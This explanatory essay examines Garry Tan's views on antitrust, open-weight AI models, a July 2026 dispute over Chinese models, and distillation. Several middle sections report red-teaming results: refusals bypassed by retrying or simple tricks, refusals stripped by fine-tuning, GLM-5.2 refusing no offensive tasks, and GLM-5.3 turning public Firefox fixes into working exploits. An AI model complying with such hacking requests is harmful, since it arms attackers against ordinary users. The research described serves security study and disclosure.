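### Strong antitrust and few limits on models

Tan wants the government to set rules for how Apple's phones connect to other companies' software, but to be wary of restricting what AI developers release. These positions are consistent if he judges a rule by whether it spreads power or concentrates it. Rules for dominant platforms take power from incumbents, but if everyone who publishes a model had to meet requirements, incumbents might be the only ones left publishing. This argument depends on a view Khan and Tan share, that the technology industry doesn't have a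 single set of interests.

Tan isn't against all AI regulation. At the Economic Club he supported the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, and cited Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI safety institute, as a thoughtful example. But he distrusts safety arguments that also protect the company making them. He is sceptical of Apple's claim that it blocked Beeper to protect its users' security and privacy, and equally of closed AI developers who give safety as a reason for keeping their weights private. His scepticism is even-handed, although a safety argument can be correct even when the company making it profits from it.

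SB 1047 fits his test less neatly. Its duties fell on developers of very expensive models, much as antitrust duties fall on dominant companies, but YC opposed it. BNN Bloomberg's *Startups get their own DC advocate with Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) quotes Nichole Rocha, a policy advocate who followed the bill closely. She thought YC's campaign was particularly influential because startups seldom join large technology companies in such fights. YC could point to the indirect harm to startups, but then applying the test would mean predicting what Meta's lawyers would advise rather than looking at who has to obey the rule.

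David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, gives a harsher explanation in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington*. He says many advocates of little tech borrow the language of antitrust to get deregulation and profitable sales of startups to big companies. As evidence, he cites Andreessen Horowitz's complaint in its agenda that regulators block acquisitions. This criticism applies more to that firm than to Tan, who asked for vigorous enforcement in his testimony and did not ask for easier mergers. Karpf thinks Tan earnestly believes that backing YC's companies and staying out of their way makes a better world.

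A more practical difficulty is that Tan's antitrust programme needs a capable government. After the 2024 election, Punchbowl News reported that he was hopeful about Trump, provided the new administration favoured little tech over Big Tech. The following spring, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners and was cutting the federal bureaucracy. Axios' *A peek inside the left and right's shaky antitrust coalition* (2025) reports that Khan responded at YC's summit that anyone who wants to check monopoly power needs a government, and that there is "a real tension" between that aim and taking the administrative state apart. The open APIs Tan asked for would need officials to decide which data a phone maker must share, what it may withhold for security, and when it is stalling.

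## How does Tan answer the safety and security case for restricting open models?

Tan has mostly answered by comparing dangers. In the June 2024 post about his trip to Washington, he accepted that there were "certainly safety concerns" about open-source technology reaching bad actors. But he thought these had "so far proven to be overblown", and that it would be "far more dangerous" to close off AI development. He cited no evidence about misuse, and in 2024 he hardly needed any, because no model, open or closed, could yet build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download a model capable of this.

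### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening what customers send, banning suspicious accounts and fixing weaknesses as people find them. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. When someone runs a downloaded copy, only the trained refusals still apply, and nobody can recall the copy. AISI warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals too. They can do this with the same fine-tuning that teaches a model to judge insurance claims, using examples of the model complying with harmful requests.

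Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude. They published this for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but AISI and SaferAI, which don't sell models, also found weak safeguards in the open models they tested.

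Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on a task that a real criminal might want done. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update, so anyone who understands the fix can attack people who don't have it yet. GLM-5.3 produced a working attack for all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that took a file from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, without a further click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, including Z.ai's own, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

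The $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, and about as much on Google's Chrome, which it failed to break into. The team's attacks on the newest Firefox versions also needed another flaw that nobody had published. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the experiment left Firefox users a little safer. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

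Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is direct evidence for Tan's claim, which was about harm that had already happened. It isn't strong evidence, because victims can take months to notice a break-in, and a criminal who runs a model on a private server leaves few signs of which model it was.

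### What the cyber lag implies

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a hacking skill that first appears in a closed model in January will be in a model anyone can download by July or August. The closed model's developer would then be able to keep the skill from criminals for only about half a year.

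AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare, and Anthropic has used it that way. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish. The company gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In one comparison that Donweb cites, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By that measure, defenders' head start lasted about four months.

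The lag between open and closed models gives Tan some support, because defenders who can use the best closed models stay ahead of criminals who depend on downloadable ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. A model six months behind Mythos Preview is useful to hackers in a way that a model six months behind the closed models of 2024 was not. Six months is also a short time for an organisation to update thousands of old machines.

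In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already made the debate about who should have access to Mythos irrelevant. This supports Tan's case against a restriction imposed only by the United States, because the US government can't delete a model that a Chinese company has already published. It doesn't address concerns about the attacks themselves.

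### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned these worries into a policy fight. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed "a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". Reports soon suggested that some officials wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones, but the government had no detailed safety standards for either.

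YC, as an organisation, signed two letters against restrictions that week. The newly formed Little Tech Association addressed one, dated 22 July, to Trump, Howard Lutnick at the Commerce Department and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Nearly 200 startups backed it. They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, Constantin reported, and warned that a ban would kill hundreds of American startups. They have a stake in the outcome, but American startups do depend on Chinese models. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* estimates that most American AI startups use Chinese weights somewhere in their products, and cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier.

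Larger companies signed the letter of 24 July. Nvidia's version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including YC, Microsoft and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and the copy that Microsoft hosts lists Google, Amazon and OpenAI among them.

Its commercial arguments are close to Tan's: lower prices, no dependence on one supplier, and control of one's own data. On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of a model once it is released. They reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" that someone could breach or that could fail in ways outsiders can't see. They also compare open models to open-source software, which has become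 safer because many people examine the code.

The comparison with Linux works only up to a point. Nobody can read and correct a trillion weights the way a programmer can read and correct a line of Linux. A Linux fix also protects everyone who installs it, but releasing a safer version of GLM doesn't stop a criminal from using the old one.

OpenAI had joined Anthropic in warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios, though an OpenAI spokesperson denied that China's progress was "an argument against openness". David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thought such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google were missing from the letter at first but signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not signed. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks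 they reconsidered because their absence had become the story. OpenAI conceded little by signing. It had warned against distillation, and although the signatories defend the technique, they object to "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had "never advocated" a ban, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei gave a reason that Tan could have used: criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so forbidding those businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without preventing attacks. He wants three other things:

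- tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China;
- action against distillation on an industrial scale;
- mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from startups and universities.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claim about defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's claim comes from computer security, where the tool that finds a flaw can also help repair it, and it applies poorly to viruses. This is also a problem for Tan, who objects to laws about dangers that haven't yet appeared. Waiting makes sense if the government can withdraw a dangerous product later, but it can't withdraw published weights.

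Mandatory testing might still work as a ban on the best open models. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add monitoring and try again. But a tester would have to judge an open model by how it behaves after someone has removed its refusals, and a very capable one might never pass. Masnick's headline about Anthropic was "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Moonshot could also ignore an American test and publish anyway. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with China's government taking part. An American test without China would first restrict American developers of open models, and startups would then depend even more on Chinese models.

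No public decision on a ban appears to have followed. Chinese models were still in use in October, when Ament and colleagues were paying providers for GLM-5.3. That month, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect developers who meet set conditions. Officials were more active on distillation, which the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had described as a form of intellectual-property theft.

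### Tan would "do nothing" about distillation

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies they suspected of distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to operators linked to Alibaba.

Two days later, at YC's Demo Day, Tan said he would "do nothing" about it. 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), a Taiwanese news summary, reports that he saw copying by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the natural result of building models on public data. He thought frontier models should count as a public good and their developers should protect their lead through pricing, not regulation. In September remarks to CNBC and TechCrunch, he also suggested an "American distillation regime" and called a single dominant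 company "the nightmare scenario".

Amodei also writes of "nightmare scenarios", but his are an authoritarian government with the world's most powerful AI, and criminals with a model that can help them kill on a large scale. He and Tan disagree in large part because they differ on which outcome they fear most.

Under Tan's "do nothing" position, breaking into someone's account would remain a crime, and he did not defend the use of stolen credentials. He would tolerate a customer paying for a model's answers and training another model on them, even if the seller's terms forbid it. YC went further than Tan in the letter it signed in July, in which it and the other signatories called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Amodei endorsed that passage, so on this point YC's official position is closer to Anthropic's than to that of Tan, its chief executive.

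The "American distillation regime" would presumably let American companies learn openly from the best closed models, which could help American open-weight models catch up with Chinese ones. Some American developers already learn from Chinese models, which they can do without breaking into any systems. Sequoia gives the example of Inkling, from Thinking Machines.

Tan argues in part that customers should control what they buy. This is persuasive for a startup that pays for thousands of answers about insurance claims and wants to train its own small model on them. It is less persuasive for an operator that uses a large network of accounts to build a rival, since sellers of software and data often forbid using their products to build competitors, and customers accept those terms. A rule could separate the two cases by scale and purpose, but Tan's "do nothing" would restrict neither.

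He also argues that the AI companies trained on other people's work without asking. This charge of inconsistency is hard to answer, because a company that defends training on novelists' work is in a poor position to object when someone trains a model on its chatbot's output. It could reply that distillation is different because a distilled model competes directly with the model it came from. But many writers and illustrators now complain that AI competes with them in the same way.

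Neither reason deals with Anthropic's security objection, that safeguards do not carry over. A distiller collects a model's useful answers and can leave out the refusals. Screening and monitoring run on the developer's machines, so they are not in the answers either. The copy can therefore pick up much of the skill without the protection. However, Z.ai could have released GLM-5.3 with equally weak safeguards without copying anyone, so this is mainly an objection to releasing dangerous skills. Distillation adds to that danger by leaving defenders less time to prepare. Amodei says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones despite the shortage of chips.

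### Would open models deter investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that open models deter investment. Developers spend heavily on a frontier model before it earns any revenue. If a cheap near-equivalent appears three months after release, they have only those three months to earn most of the money back, and investors may decide not to fund the next model.

Tan responds that he wants frontier models to keep a price premium. They have so far, since customers still pay nine times as much for Claude Fable 5.2 as for GLM-5.3. OpenAI and Anthropic also received most of the venture money invested in American startups in the first half of 2026, when open models were already close behind. The effect Ball describes may exist, but it hasn't been large enough to stop investors from funding these companies.

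Pricing would do little to prevent the copying. If each of the 151 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), they would cost about $6 million in total at Fable 5.2's $40 per million tokens. To raise that to $100 million, Anthropic would have to charge every customer about $660 per million tokens, which few startups could pay. A developer can charge the premium only while it is ahead, and unrestricted distillation would shorten that time.
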